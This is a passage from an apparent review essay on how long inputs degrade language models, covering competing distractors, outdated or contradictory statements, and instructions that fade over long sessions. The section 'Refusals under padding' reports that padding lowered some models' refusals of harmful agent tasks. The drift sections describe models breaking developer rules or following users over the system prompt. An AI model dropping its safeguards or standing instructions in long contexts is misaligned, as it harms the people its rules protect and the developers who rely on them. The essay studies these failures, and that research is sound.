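| 5 | 3.26 | 1.79 |

About half the loss arises because the question is unanswerable. The rest is model error, which could come from favouring the last code. At 32,000 tokens, with about 50 rival codes, the unanswerable question accounts for about 3.9 of a typical loss of 4.8. The contrast between neutral and competing text is real, but the figure of 11% to 21% overstates how badly a model performs when the input contains a way to identify the right answer, such as the date on a travel policy.

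### Attention predicted the loss better than length did

Liu also measured how much attention the evidence received. For each model, Liu took the eight attention heads that gave the evidence the most weight in the short input and averaged their weight on it when the model was about to answer. With competing text, this average fell from 0.51–0.77 to 0.17–0.31, depending on the model.

Across 126,473 trials, the logarithm of this weight explained 35% to 58% of the variation in loss, depending on the model, while the logarithm of the input length explained 2% to 8%. After accounting for the weight, the number of rivals explained at most 4 percentage points more, which suggests that rivals increase loss by drawing attention away from the evidence.

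These trials covered only 512 to 2,048 tokens, so length had little chance to affect the results. But the results were similar for the two models Liu tested between 8,000 and 32,000 tokens, where attention explained about a third of the variation and length explained 2% to 3%. In inputs without competing content, attention explained only 2% to 10%, because there was hardly any loss to explain.

The measurements don't prove that lost attention causes the errors. Liu did not change the attention weights to see whether the answers changed too, and a common cause, such as uncertainty between two codes, might both spread a model's attention and make it answer badly. All the retrieval results also come from one artificial task in which the question repeats the exact wording of the evidence, whereas an employee who asks about "a hotel in Vienna" may need a clause headed "accommodation, EU capitals".

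### The first tenth of hard distractors

Gao and colleagues predicted from their convexity argument that the first few look-alikes do the most harm, and they tested this on more natural questions. They used general-knowledge questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA, PopQA and HotpotQA, the last of which requires the model to combine facts. Each input contained a passage with the answer and enough distractors, each 100 to 150 tokens long, to bring the total to between 4,000 and 128,000 tokens.

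The researchers used three kinds of distractor. Easy ones repeated sentences such as "The grass is green." Random ones came from arbitrary Wikipedia articles. For hard ones, a search program picked Wikipedia passages related to the question, and a language model removed any that contained the answer. Unlike the rival passages in Liu's experiment, these leave the question answerable. The researchers raised the share of hard distractors in steps from 0% to 100%, replacing easy or random ones so that the total length stayed fixed.

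With easy filler at 128,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B answered 87% of the Natural Questions correctly. Accuracy fell to 72.5% when 10% of the distractors were hard and to 62% when all of them were. The drop ratio is the share of the total loss that occurs when the first 10% become hard, here 14.5 of 25 points, or 0.58. If every hard distractor did equal harm, the ratio would be 0.1. Qwen3-Next-80B, the largest of the four models tested, had a ratio of 0.50 on the same questions, with a smaller total loss of 14 points.

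The "first tenth" is about a hundred passages at 128,000 tokens and about three at 4,000 tokens. In some short inputs, those three did no measurable harm. But even 1%, about ten passages in the longest inputs, cut Qwen2.5-7B's TriviaQA score from 81% to 63%.

Other studies have also kept length fixed and varied the content:

- Repantis, Gawde and colleagues (2026), in *Separating Semantic Competition from Context Length in RAG Reading*, gave two small models 20 short passages, about 1,500 tokens in all. With 19 hard distractors, the share of exactly correct answers by one of them, Phi-2, fell from 52.5% to 24.5%. Swapping 15 of the 19 for weakly related passages brought it back only to 30.5%.
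- *Back to the Question* (2026) made the same separation with pictures. When the researchers replaced distracting images with black ones of equal length, most of the harm disappeared, and they attributed 69% to 81% of it to content.
- *The Intrusion Pathway* (2026) reports that irrelevant text lowered a model's score for the right answer by an amount that stopped growing at about 50 tokens.

The small recovery in the experiment by Repantis and colleagues does not necessarily favour length as the explanation, because four hard distractors remained in the input. If the first few distractors do the most harm, removing the other fifteen should help only a little. With longer passages, the second model, Qwen2.5-1.5B, showed no recovery in exact answers.

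### What happens when someone filters the input

Removing distractors also shortens the input. Gao and colleagues tried to separate the two effects with two filtering tests, each of which cut an input from 131,000 tokens to 27,000. One test removed the hard passages from a mix of 80% hard and 20% random passages, and the other removed the random passages from the reverse mix.

Accuracy rose almost equally in both tests as the input shrank to 47,000 tokens. Removing hard passages gave better results only in the last step, when they made up 3% of one input and 97% of the other. Gao and colleagues conclude that filtering helps mainly because it shortens the input, and that removing hard distractors in particular helps only when almost none are left.

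A further test shortened the input while keeping the share of hard passages at 20%, 50% or 80%. Accuracy rose along much the same curve in all three cases, which the researchers attributed to length alone. But the amount of hard text also fell, from about 105,000 tokens to 22,000 in the 80% version, so the improvement could have come from either change.

The test that removed random passages is better evidence because accuracy rose even though the hard text stayed at about 26,000 tokens. Either length itself matters, or random Wikipedia passages also compete with the evidence.

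### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Liu found that longer input did not harm retrieval, while Gao and colleagues attribute most of the gain from filtering to the shorter input it produces. Their scores for inputs without hard distractors help explain the difference. The table shows averages across Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the last column gives results with only hard distractors for comparison. It leaves out PopQA because one published score (91% for Qwen2.5-7B with 128,000 tokens of random text, against 74.5% at half that length) looks like a misprint.

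| Model | Repeated sentence, 4,000 → 128,000 tokens | Random Wikipedia, 4,000 → 128,000 tokens | All hard, 4,000 → 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 75% → 58% | 68% → 33% | 55% → 22% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83% → 73% | 79% → 37% | 72% → 28% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91% → 84% | 89% → 75% | 80% → 63% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 94% → 94% | 92% → 86% | 88% → 78% |

The size of the drop depends heavily on the filler. In Qwen2.5-7B, the same increase in length lowered the score by 10 points when the filler was a repeated sentence and by 42 when it was random Wikipedia text. Random passages contain names, dates and places that can be mistaken for answers, so they are not neutral in Liu's sense. When Gao and colleagues removed them in the filtering test, they removed some competing content as well as reducing the length.

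The effect of the repeated sentence also depends on the model. Qwen3-Next-80B lost no accuracy with it, even at 128,000 tokens, but the smaller models did. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, is larger than any model in Liu's retrieval tests, so size alone doesn't explain why Liu found no loss. The task probably explains it, because matching "the secret code of the river" word for word is easier than finding the answer to a natural question. Liu's inputs were also shorter, and Llama-3.1-8B lost only about 3 points with the repeated sentence at lengths up to 32,000 tokens.

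These differences don't remove the clash entirely. A 128,000-token input with 20% hard distractors contains about 26,000 tokens of hard text. A 32,000-token input made up only of hard distractors contains slightly more. If only competition mattered, models should do at least as well on the longer input, provided the rest of it is the repeated sentence. Yet across all four question sets, Qwen2.5-7B scored 38% on the longer input and 53% on the shorter one, and Llama-3.1-8B scored 70% and 76%. Qwen3-Next-80B scored about the same on both.

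In the two smaller models, neutral text made hard distractors more harmful. Without hard distractors, the same extension from 32,000 to 128,000 tokens lowered each model's score by only 3 or 4 points. The attention formula doesn't explain this either. At the measured average, one hard token counts as much as 340 easy ones, so 100,000 easy tokens should weigh no more than 300 hard ones, about 1% of the total. Greater distances or too little training on long inputs may be the cause, but that can't be determined from these experiments.

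The retrieval experiments show fairly clearly that text resembling the evidence, and especially text contradicting it, does far more harm per token than neutral text. Neutral text does little harm by itself, but it can make existing competition worse in small models. The largest model tested showed no such effect. For the hotel question, removing the contractors' policy should help much more than removing a canteen menu, but removing 200 menus may also help a small model.

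### Reasoning over long inputs

The evidence that longer input does harm is stronger for tasks where the model has to work something out, because the essay experiment tested such a task. But it used only two open models, of 7 and 8 billion parameters, and both are now old.

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Positional Failures in Long-Context LLMs*, tested nine models, including DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K2.6. They placed maths problems among other text made up of solved maths problems, unsolved ones, or ordinary prose. Unlike Du and colleagues, they kept each problem in one piece.

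When the test problem came at the end of the input, length had almost no effect on scores. Increasing the solved problems from 8,000 to 64,000 tokens lowered no model's score by more than 2 points, or one of the 50 test problems.

When the problem was in the middle, accuracy depended on the surrounding text. Most models lost little accuracy when that text was ordinary prose, but Qwen2.5-7B lost accuracy at 32,000 and 64,000 tokens. When the surrounding text consisted of solved problems, Xiaomi's MiMo-v2-Flash lost 12 points at 8,000 tokens and 88 at 64,000, while DeepSeek-V3.2 lost none at any length. When it consisted of unsolved problems, even the four newest models lost between 16 and 56 points.

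Most of these errors look like answers to the wrong problem. When the problem was in the middle, 76% of the wrong answers from the first five models tested matched the solution to a surrounding problem, compared with 22% when it was at the end. At 8,000 tokens, adding a second copy of the problem at the end brought all nine models to within 4 points of their normal score. The models could still do the maths, but the added text made it harder for them to identify which problem to solve.

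*Understanding LLM Performance Degradation in Multi-Instance Processing* (2026) reports a similar result for prompts that ask a model to process many items at once. Performance fell as the number of items grew, but lengthening each item with irrelevant text had little further effect.

Length can therefore harm reasoning even when the input contains no competing answer, but the clear demonstrations come from small, older models in tests that placed the evidence far from the question. In newer models, large losses appear when the added text contains other problems that the model could solve by mistake. None of these experiments shows how a current leading model reasons when a long, neutral text separates the evidence from the question. The longest reasoning tests used about 64,000 tokens, a small fraction of the million that such models accept.

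## Experiments on contradictory and outdated statements

Company documents usually contain some clue to which statement is current, such as a date or a note naming the policy they replace, whereas the conflicting codes in Liu's experiment did not. A model that uses these clues could handle many old policies, but one that relies on position or repetition will do worse as old policies accumulate.

### Three meanings of "most recent"

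Suppose a search program gives the travel assistant three entries about hotels in Vienna, in this order:

| Place in the text | Date | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| First | 12 January 2026 | Limit raised from €140 to €180 a night |
| Second | 3 March 2026 | Note for the auditors: staff at the 2025 trade fair could claim €160 |
| Third | 8 February 2024 | Limit set at €140 a night |

The last entry in the text gives €140. The entry with the latest date gives €160, but it only reports a past exception. The employee needs the €180 figure, which comes from the latest update to the standing limit. A model that favours text near the end will answer €140, and one that picks the newest date will answer €160.

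Few experiments separate all three. Tests of updating usually list the entries in chronological order without dates, so the latest update to an item is also its last mention in the text. A bias towards late text would then help the model.

### Hundreds of updates to the same item

In psychology, proactive interference occurs when earlier memories get in the way of a later one, as when someone types an old password after changing it. *Unable to Forget* (Wang and Sun, 2025) adapts a standard test of this effect for language models. The prompt lists categories to track, such as "visual art" and "landform", followed by a series of category-value pairs that update them. For example, visual art is first Braque, then Pollock, then Basquiat, with updates to the other categories in between. At the end, the model must give the current value of every category.

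The main experiment used 46 categories, with updates in shuffled order. Increasing the updates per category from 3 to 400 lengthened the stream from 138 pairs to 18,400, or very roughly 100,000 tokens.

Accuracy fell log-linearly with the number of updates, so a model that lost 30 points between 4 and 40 updates would lose about another 30 between 40 and 400. The largest and medium-sized models all started at 100%. The largest still did fairly well at 400 updates, but all except one of the medium-sized models fell to zero. Choosing at random among a category's values would give 33% at 3 updates and 0.25% at 400, so the largest models clearly used the order of the updates.

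With few updates, a wrong answer was usually a value from just before the current one. With more updates, wrong answers came from much earlier in the stream, and a few had never appeared in it. At the highest update counts, values that had never appeared became common, and many of the other wrong answers came from the first few updates.

Wang and Sun also inserted instructions to forget the earlier values, or statements that most of them were outdated, but accuracy barely improved. The order of the updates had a larger effect. When the updates came in a fixed sequence instead of a shuffled one, accuracy stayed almost perfect up to some threshold and then dropped abruptly to nearly zero.

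### Was it the updates or the length?

In the main experiment, the number of updates and the length of the input rise together, so the results can't show which causes the fall. Wang and Sun ran two more tests to separate these effects, each with 125 or 350 updates per category. In one, they increased the number of categories from 1 to 46 and asked about all of them, so the input grew. In the other, the input always contained all 46 categories, and they varied only how many they asked about.

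Accuracy fell log-linearly even when length was fixed. Meta's Llama 4 Maverick was almost always right when reporting two categories, but its accuracy was below 5% when reporting all 46. Wang and Sun conclude that the models are limited by interference rather than length.

However, the fixed-length test varies how many answers the model has to give at once, not the number of outdated values. Each category had at least 124 of them throughout. Maverick's result suggests that a large model can pick the current value out of more than a hundred old ones if it has to do so only twice.

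When a model had to report two categories with 125 updates each, the stream contained 250 pairs in the growing version of the test and 5,750 in the fixed version, but accuracy was nearly the same. Making the stream 23 times longer therefore did little harm when the extra pairs belonged to other categories, which agrees with Liu's finding that codes for other nouns hardly mattered.

The most likely cause of the fall in the main experiment is therefore the growing number of old values for the same item. Wang and Sun did not test this directly by replacing old values with filler while keeping the length fixed. In the main experiment, they also asked for all 46 values at once, which is the hardest condition. When an employee asks an assistant for one hotel limit from a folder with four old policies, the task is much easier.

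With 20 updates per category, lengthening each value from one word to ten also brought every model's accuracy below 40%, although ten words are harder to copy correctly than one.

Across 30 open models, those with more parameters resisted interference better, but context window size made no measurable difference. Parameter count and window size together explained only 26% of the variation in resistance between models, so most of it must come from something else, such as training.

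### First value against latest value

In *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, Chattaraj and Raj (2026) used a similar stream with 46 categories. They asked models for the latest value of each category, as before, and separately for the first value. Asking for the first value tests retroactive interference, where later material gets in the way of earlier material. They ran both tests on 39 models, with 3 to 300 mentions of each category.

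Average accuracy for first values was 94% at 3 mentions, 96% at 50, 73% at 100 and 25% at 300. Average accuracy for latest values also started at 94% but fell to 3%. All 39 models did better on first values, whereas people in comparable experiments usually remember the newer item better.

The gap between accuracy on first values and on latest values varied widely across models. Chattaraj and Raj summarised each model's accuracy across all levels in a score with a maximum of about 188. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 178 on first values and 170 on latest values. GPT-5 scored 186 and 99, and OpenAI's o1, an early reasoning model, scored 186 and 22.

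Part of the gap probably comes from the design, because the two questions are not equally hard even though they use the same stream. The stream opens with one entry for each of the 46 categories, so a model can answer the question about first values by copying the first 46 entries, where no category repeats. The latest values are scattered among outdated ones. If the order of the updates is random, a model has to go back about 200 entries from the end to find the latest value of every category, and more than 150 of those entries are outdated.

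Some models' context windows were also too small for the longest streams. At 300 mentions, the stream contains 13,800 pairs, or at least 40,000 tokens. The 39 models include GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose largest version accepts about 16,000 tokens. If software cut off the end of the stream to make it fit, it removed the latest values.

The score for o1 also looks odd. A model would score almost exactly 22 if it answered perfectly at 3 mentions and got everything wrong from 10 mentions onwards. But o1 recalled first values perfectly at 300 mentions, so a collapse at 10 looks more like a problem with the form of its answers than gradual interference. Chattaraj and Raj take the score as a sign that reasoning helps with first values but not with latest ones, but the score is too weak as evidence to support that.

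Of the wrong answers to the question about latest values, 56% were older values from the right category, and 42.5% contained no value at all. Only 0.2% were invented values, far fewer than Wang and Sun found at high update counts. The two teams also disagree about where errors begin. Chattaraj and Raj found that with few mentions, the intruding values came mostly from the start of the stream rather than from just before the current value. With many mentions, they came on average from the middle, as they would if chosen at random from the old values. A bias toward the first value therefore can't explain the worst results.

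Across both questions, more than 97% of the errors carried no sign of doubt, but in about 45% of all errors the model produced no value, which a user would notice. The other errors are dangerous because the model states an outdated value as if it were current. For example, an employee who is told "€140 under the travel policy" has no reason to check the amount.

As in the earlier study, window size did not predict performance. The number of parameters did not predict accuracy on latest values either, but the estimated parameter counts are doubtful, since Chattaraj and Raj list GPT-5 and its much smaller "nano" version at the same 2.5 trillion.

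### When sources disagree, which position wins?

Most contradictions in a shared folder are between separate documents rather than entries in a neat log. The search program often gives the model these documents in an arbitrary order, and experiments on the effect of that order have produced opposite results.

Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts*, found that the first source has a disproportionate influence on a model's summary. They had seven models summarise sources that disagreed or that described different things with the same name. To measure each source's influence, they removed sources in every combination and calculated how much less likely the same summary became. In Llama-3.1-8B's summaries of things with the same name, which had about three sources on average, the first source had 69% of the influence, against an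 equal share of 34%. In its summaries of opposing views, the first source had 35%, against an equal share of 22%. All seven models favoured the first source, and reshuffling the sources didn't remove the first position's advantage.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, also found a small advantage for early text. The test used controversial yes-or-no questions with one web paragraph for each side. Llama-3.1-70B was 3.5% more likely to keep its original answer if the paragraph supporting that answer came first.

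In other tests, later text had more influence. Carletti, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *When Text and Numbers Disagree*, gave seven open models 16 readings of a risk score and a short verbal summary. Either the readings pointed to a high next value and the summary to a low one, or the reverse. Nearly all the models did better when the correct source came second. Kate, Rizk and colleagues (2025), in *How Good Are LLMs at Processing Tool Outputs?*, tested much longer inputs, with 80,000 tokens of records such as hotel offers or flight seats. Models were generally more accurate when the record they needed came later. These inputs contained many similar records but no contradictory ones.

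Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, found that the order of conflicting sources can affect models in opposite ways. They asked 12 models factual questions and gave them a text and a set of short database facts, with one of the two sources false. When a correct text came before a false database fact, Qwen3-8B scored about 20 points higher than in the reverse order, while DeepSeek-V3.2 scored about 8 points lower.

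| Study | Task | Input | Position with the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chattaraj and Raj | Recall the first or latest of many values | 138 to 13,800 pairs | First |
| Yang and colleagues | Summarise sources that differ | About 3 to 5 sources on average | First |
| Naphade | Answer yes or no from two opposed paragraphs | About 800 words | First, slightly |
| Carletti and colleagues | Predict high or low from text and numbers | 16 readings and a short summary | Later |
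| Kate and colleagues | Find a record in a tool's output | 80,000 tokens | Later |
| Zhao and colleagues | Answer a factual question from text and database facts | 330 to 390 tokens on average | Depends on the model |

Qwen3-8B and DeepSeek-V3.2 gave opposite results on the same questions and sources, so the model alone can reverse the effect. Model size may be involved. *MILLSTONE* (Triedman and Shmatikov, 2025), a study of how arguments sway models on contested issues, cites *ConflictBank* (2024) for the finding that larger models favour later evidence, and randomises the order of its own arguments for that reason. But Yang and colleagues tested some of the largest models, and these favoured early evidence.

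The effect of order can also reverse between tasks for the same model. Llama-3.1-70B leaned towards the first paragraph on Naphade's yes-or-no questions, but in Zhao and colleagues' experiment it scored 1 to 4 points higher when the correct source came second. Both differences are small, so this model may have no strong preference for either position.

The kind of output required probably matters more. A summary tends to follow the order of its sources, so the first source can shape the opening and much of the wording even if the model doesn't treat it as more credible. A measure of influence on wording would detect this. Carletti and colleagues, by contrast, read the prediction from the probabilities of two answer letters. The model had no room to reason, and the last source was close to the answer position, where residual connections favour late text.

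Input length alone does not explain whether models favored earlier or later statements. They favored early values in some very long streams and later sources in some very short prompts. None of the six experiments lengthened the input around a fixed pair of contradictory statements, which would directly test whether order matters more in a large folder.

Reasoning models were less sensitive to order. In the experiment by Zhao and colleagues, order changed the scores of the nine ordinary models by an average of 6.1 points when the false statement was a database fact and 2.9 points when it was a text. For the three reasoning models, the averages were 3.3 and 0.6. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap for false database facts also shrank from 7.7 points to 4.2 in its reasoning version. Naphade found that step-by-step reasoning made almost no difference, but the models in that experiment reasoned only after they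 had answered.

### What became of "lost in the middle"

The best-known result on position comes from *Lost in the Middle* (2023), in which Nelson Liu and colleagues moved the relevant information to different places in a long input. Accuracy followed the U-shaped curve that theorists have since tried to explain.

Later experiments don't show a single pattern in how position affects accuracy. Kate and colleagues tested tool outputs and found that accuracy tended to rise towards the end, but the size of the position effect differed greatly between models. Accuracy varied by 5% between the best and worst of eight positions for GPT-4o, and by 75% for Mistral Large. Mistral Large's accuracy also fell the most with length, dropping 91% between 10,000 and 80,000 tokens, compared with 7% for GPT-4o. A strong position effect may therefore be one symptom of a general difficulty with long inputs.

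However, models still do worse on material in the middle of the context when the surrounding text competes with it. Even the newest models that Zhang and colleagues tested did much worse on a maths problem in the middle when other unsolved problems surrounded it.

Most studies of contradictions use only two sources, so they provide little evidence about statements in the middle of a long context. In the 300-document folder, the current policy could be document 150 and the old one document 290. If a model favors the second of two short paragraphs, the company can infer very little from that about which policy the model would follow.

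### Dates, reliability notes and repetition

If documents carry dates, a model can use those instead of relying on position. Carletti and colleagues tested this with text and numbers that covered different periods and had explicit timestamps. The newer source was always right, and it could come first or second in the prompt. The models were far more accurate with dates than without them. Gemma-2-9B did well in both orders, while several others still did better when the newer source came last.

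Most models lost more accuracy when a source was marked as unreliable than in the test with dates. The researchers marked a source as unreliable by removing half of the 16 readings or by adding a statement that the text came from incomplete or corrupted observations. The loss is partly understandable for the numbers, because eight readings can still show a clear trend and a gap in a series doesn't make the remaining values false. The explicit warning about the text is a fairer test of whether models discount a doubtful source.

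Accuracy fell most when the prompt stated that a forecasting tool had analysed the same readings, and then gave a forecast that contradicted them. Some Qwen and Gemma models followed this forecast so consistently that their accuracy fell almost to zero when the readings came before it. The Llama and Mistral models were much less affected. All seven models have at most 14 billion parameters, so larger ones may behave differently.

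The success with dates came in a very simple setting, where following the newer source always gave the right answer. Yang and colleagues also tested conflicts over time, but most of theirs required at least two steps of reasoning about when a statement was true. GPT-5 answered 68% of them correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered 62%, and Llama-3.1-8B answered only 19.5%. The inputs averaged two or three statements, so the stronger models got about a third wrong even without a long text to search. The auditors' note in the Vienna log is this harder kind of conflict, because it has the newest date but describes the past.

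Repetition is a misleading cue that becomes more common as a folder grows. Naphade gave models up to ten documents that all contradicted their initial answer. The documents were either independent or rewordings of a single document, and the rewordings changed more answers in all four models. One version of Gemini 2.5 changed its answer in 76% of cases with rewordings and 64% with independent documents. A shared drive full of emails that quote the old €140 limit could have a similar effect, although the test documents had no dates that might have led the models to discount them.

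### Does seeing both sides help?

GPT-5.1 gave exactly the right answer to 87% of Zhao and colleagues' questions when all the evidence was correct. This fell to 32% when they replaced the database facts with false ones but kept the correct text, and to 52% when the text was false and the database facts were correct. Using both sources is therefore clearly worse than using only the correct one, but not worse than using only the false one.

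The scoring makes the loss look somewhat worse than it is. In one example, correct data gave New York City as the place where Richard Nixon died, and a false text gave Los Angeles. GPT-4o answered with both cities, which counts as an error. A user who can't tell which city is correct would find both answers with a warning more useful than one confident guess.

Opposing evidence can also make a model harder to mislead. When Naphade started with one document on each side, models needed more added documents to change their answers. Repetition also had less effect, though this was consistent only in Llama-3.1-70B.

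Models can recognise contradictions when the input is short. In Naphade's tests, every question had documents on both sides. Models flagged the conflict more than 89.8% of the time and matched documents to the right side more than 76.2% of the time. A model that always reported a conflict would score 100% on the first measure, so that figure alone doesn't show how well models tell conflict from agreement.

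The inputs averaged about nine paragraphs, or 3,500 words. Most other tests of disagreeing sources used even shorter inputs: two to six pieces of evidence on average for Yang and colleagues, a few hundred tokens for Zhao and colleagues, and a page or less for Carletti and colleagues. These tests therefore cannot show whether models notice fewer contradictions as inputs grow. The long inputs in the other studies were either artificial update streams, where the model had to report a value, not flag a conflict, or tool outputs without contradictions. A model that compares two adjacent paragraphs well might still miss a conflict between two policies 300,000 tokens apart.

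Detecting a conflict doesn't guarantee a good answer. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell, from a model's internal activity, whether an input contained a conflict. Given one input with a conflict and one without, the classifier scored the one with the conflict higher more than 85% of the time for most types of conflict. It may have picked up other differences between the inputs, since some contained text written by GPT-5. But the signal was strong even for temporal conflicts, most of which Llama-3.1-8B answered wrongly. The researchers then shifted the model's internal activity away from the first source and towards an average of all the sources. Llama's accuracy on temporal conflicts rose from 19.5% to 38.7%, but the larger GPT-OSS-20B improved by less than a percentage point.

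Reasoning about the conflict can also lead a model to the wrong source. When GPT-4o worked through the Nixon question step by step, it dropped New York City and chose Los Angeles because the false text was more detailed. Zhao and colleagues tried to prevent such errors by having models list every candidate answer with an explanation before choosing one. With this method, GPT-4o got the Nixon question right. Across the simpler questions, its score rose from 54 to 63 when the database facts were false but fell from 70 to 64 when the text was false.

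## Experiments on whether instructions still hold in long inputs

The employee's question about a hotel in Vienna shares words with the travel policy, which helps the model find clause 7. The developer's instruction to name the clause applies to every answer, but nothing in her question resembles it. When a model gradually departs from standing instructions like this one, researchers call it drift.

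Suppose that after twenty questions the assistant answers "€180" and leaves out the clause. Any of three failures could be the cause:

- The model has forgotten the rule. The instruction is still in the input but no longer affects the answer.
- A lower-ranking instruction has won. The employee wrote earlier that clause numbers annoy her, and the model obeyed her instead of the developer.
- The model is copying itself. It happened to leave out the number once, and its own earlier answers have become the pattern.

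The answer looks the same in all three cases, but the remedies differ. Repeating the rule should help a model that has forgotten it, and may do little for one that is imitating twenty of its own replies. (Instructions planted by outsiders are a separate problem.)

### Prohibitions that faded

Gamage (2026) argues in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* that models keep doing what they were told to do but slip back into doing what they were told not to do. Twelve models worked through a scripted session debugging a web application. In the second turn (a turn is one message and the reply to it), the model read a policy file with three requirements and five prohibitions, all about the form of its replies. At turn 5, 10, 13, 16, 20 or 25, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the report against all eight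 rules.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of its reports at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the required incident number every time. Gamage recorded each rule separately for four models. One of them, Google's Gemma 4 31B, broke no rule at any turn in these runs. The others obeyed each rule at turn 5 and turn 25 as follows, with 30 reports behind each figure:

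| Rule | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen 3.5 | Nemotron 120B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start with "STATUS:" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 57% → 100% |
| Include the incident number | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 37% → 100% |
| End with an audit tag | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% | 43% → 87% |
| No bullet points | 73% → 20% | 60% → 10% | 77% → 63% |
| No code blocks | 100% → 53% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 100% |
| No headers | 100% → 87% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
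| No first person | 100% → 97% | 100% → 93% | 100% → 97% |
| No "however" | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 97% |

Most of the decline came from models breaking the ban on bullet points, and much of the rest came from one model breaking the ban on code blocks. Models mostly kept following the other prohibitions, while Qwen 3.5 mostly ignored one of the requirements from the start. So the split between prohibitions and requirements is less general than the title suggests. Bullet points suit a detailed incident report far more than the word "however" does, and the rules that models stopped following may just be the ones that go against a strong habit.

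Models could also produce this pattern by copying their earlier replies. Each "STATUS:" in an earlier reply is an example for the next one. Obeying a ban on bullet points leaves no such example, but a bulleted list that breaks the ban at turn 10 is still in the input at turn 16, where the model can copy it. Gamage acknowledges that copying may exaggerate the decline and that the experiment cannot separate it from forgetting. Gamage also did not correct for report length, and a longer report gives a model more chances to use a bullet point.

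For the other eight models, the published results show only whether a report broke any rule. Of all twelve models, seven broke a rule more often at turn 25 than at turn 5, three less often, and two equally often. GPT-4o-mini broke at least one rule in every report at every depth, so the length of the session can't explain its failures.

Gamage treats the formatting rules as stand-ins for security rules such as "never reveal a password", but has not tested rules of that kind. The models also got the policy from a file that the user asked them to read. A developer's rule in the system prompt ranks higher, and models might follow it for longer.

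### A requirement that faded too

*Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files* (McMillan, 2026) offers a counterexample to the idea that requirements persist. Programming tools such as Claude Code read a file of project rules at the start of each session. McMillan's file included a rule that the model must begin every function (a self-contained block of code) it wrote or changed with the comment "// @tracked". Across 1,650 sessions, McMillan varied the length of the file from 25 to 500 lines, moved the rule to five different places in a 250-line file, and spread the guidance over several files. Some sessions included a second file with a rule against such comments.

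None of these changes had a detectable effect. For file length and the contradictory file, the data were 10 to 20 times more probable if there was no effect than if there was one. The evidence is weaker for position and the number of files, where the tests only failed to find an effect. McMillan ran enough sessions to be almost certain of detecting a 15-point difference, but had about a 30% chance of missing a 10-point effect of file length. Even the longest file was probably only a few thousand tokens, so the result is weak evidence of whether a model would follow a rule in the 600,000 tokens of the hotel case.

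Compliance did fall as the model wrote more code. Each additional function lowered the odds of compliance by about 5.6%. If that rate were steady, a model that tagged its first function 90% of the time would tag its sixteenth about 79% of the time. But much of the decline came within the first three or four functions, and it appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved many functions.

McMillan noticed this pattern during the analysis and had not planned to test it, so it is weaker evidence. It went in the same direction in a second codebase and with a second model. But the functions a model writes late in a session may also differ in kind from earlier ones, such as by being small helpers, and the type of work clearly affected compliance, which differed by 26 points between two of the tasks.

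### Refusals under padding

Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so this rule doesn't have to appear in the input. A model can't lose it among other text, but may stop applying it. *When Refusals Fail* (Hadeliya, Jauhar and colleagues, 2025) tested this with AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks and harmless counterparts that require a model to use simulated tools such as a search engine. The study used the easiest version of each task, with step-by-step instructions, and added between 1,000 and 200,000 tokens of padding.

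They report that models with windows of one to two million tokens had lost more than half their performance by 100,000 tokens. Grok 4 Fast, which has a two-million-token window, declined most abruptly, between 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, and completed none of the harmless tasks at 200,000. GPT-4.1-nano, which has a one-million-token window, declined more gradually, from 80% to 40% on harmless tasks at 200,000 tokens. DeepSeek-V3.1 lost only about 10 points, despite having the smallest window of the four models tested.

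The effect of padding on refusals differed by model. GPT-4.1-nano refused about 5% of harmful requests without padding and about 40% with 200,000 tokens of it. Grok 4 Fast started at about 80% and refused less as the padding grew. Hadeliya and colleagues give its final rate as about 10% in their abstract but as half the original rate in their results. GPT-5 refused most requests at every length.

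A refusal rate alone doesn't show whether a model is being cautious or is confused. At 200,000 tokens, Grok 4 Fast refused less often, but it could also carry out very little of the harmful tasks, so the drop in refusals doesn't necessarily mean more danger. GPT-4.1-nano refused more often, but this isn't clearly a gain in safety, because its performance on harmless tasks was also falling and the researchers suspect that something other than safety training triggered some of the refusals.

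These figures also come from an unfavourable arrangement. Random tokens followed the task, so up to 200,000 tokens separated the request from the point where the model began to act. Performance declined more slowly when the padding came before the task. The type of padding also mattered, at least for GPT-4.1-nano. Fiction hurt performance least, followed by Wikipedia articles on the topic and then random tokens, while descriptions of other tasks hurt it most. This fits the earlier finding that models given a long input of maths problems often solve the wrong one.

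### Replacing the model's earlier replies

In *IHDec*, Liu, Jang and colleagues (2026) came closest to isolating the third failure, copying. They used conversations in which the user contradicts the system prompt. In one, the system prompt requires two paragraphs in capital letters and the user asks for a single paragraph in lower case. The model should follow the system prompt, but an earlier reply may already have followed the user.

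Nicole Liu and colleagues kept the system prompt and the user's messages the same and changed only the earlier replies. One version kept the original replies. Another replaced each reply with "I understand. Let me help you with your request." For a third version, they deleted the conflicting demands from the user's earlier message, had GPT-4o answer what was left, and inserted that answer into the original conversation.

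Obedience to the system prompt improved with the neutral sentence and improved again with the GPT-4o replies, in every group of conversations. Some of the disobedience must have come from the original replies. Forgetting and the user's competing demand can't explain the improvement, because the version with GPT-4o replies kept that demand and left the system prompt about as far back. Shortening the input doesn't explain it either, since the full-length GPT-4o replies worked better than a single neutral sentence. However, the GPT-4o replies may also have helped by giving the model a good example to imitate.

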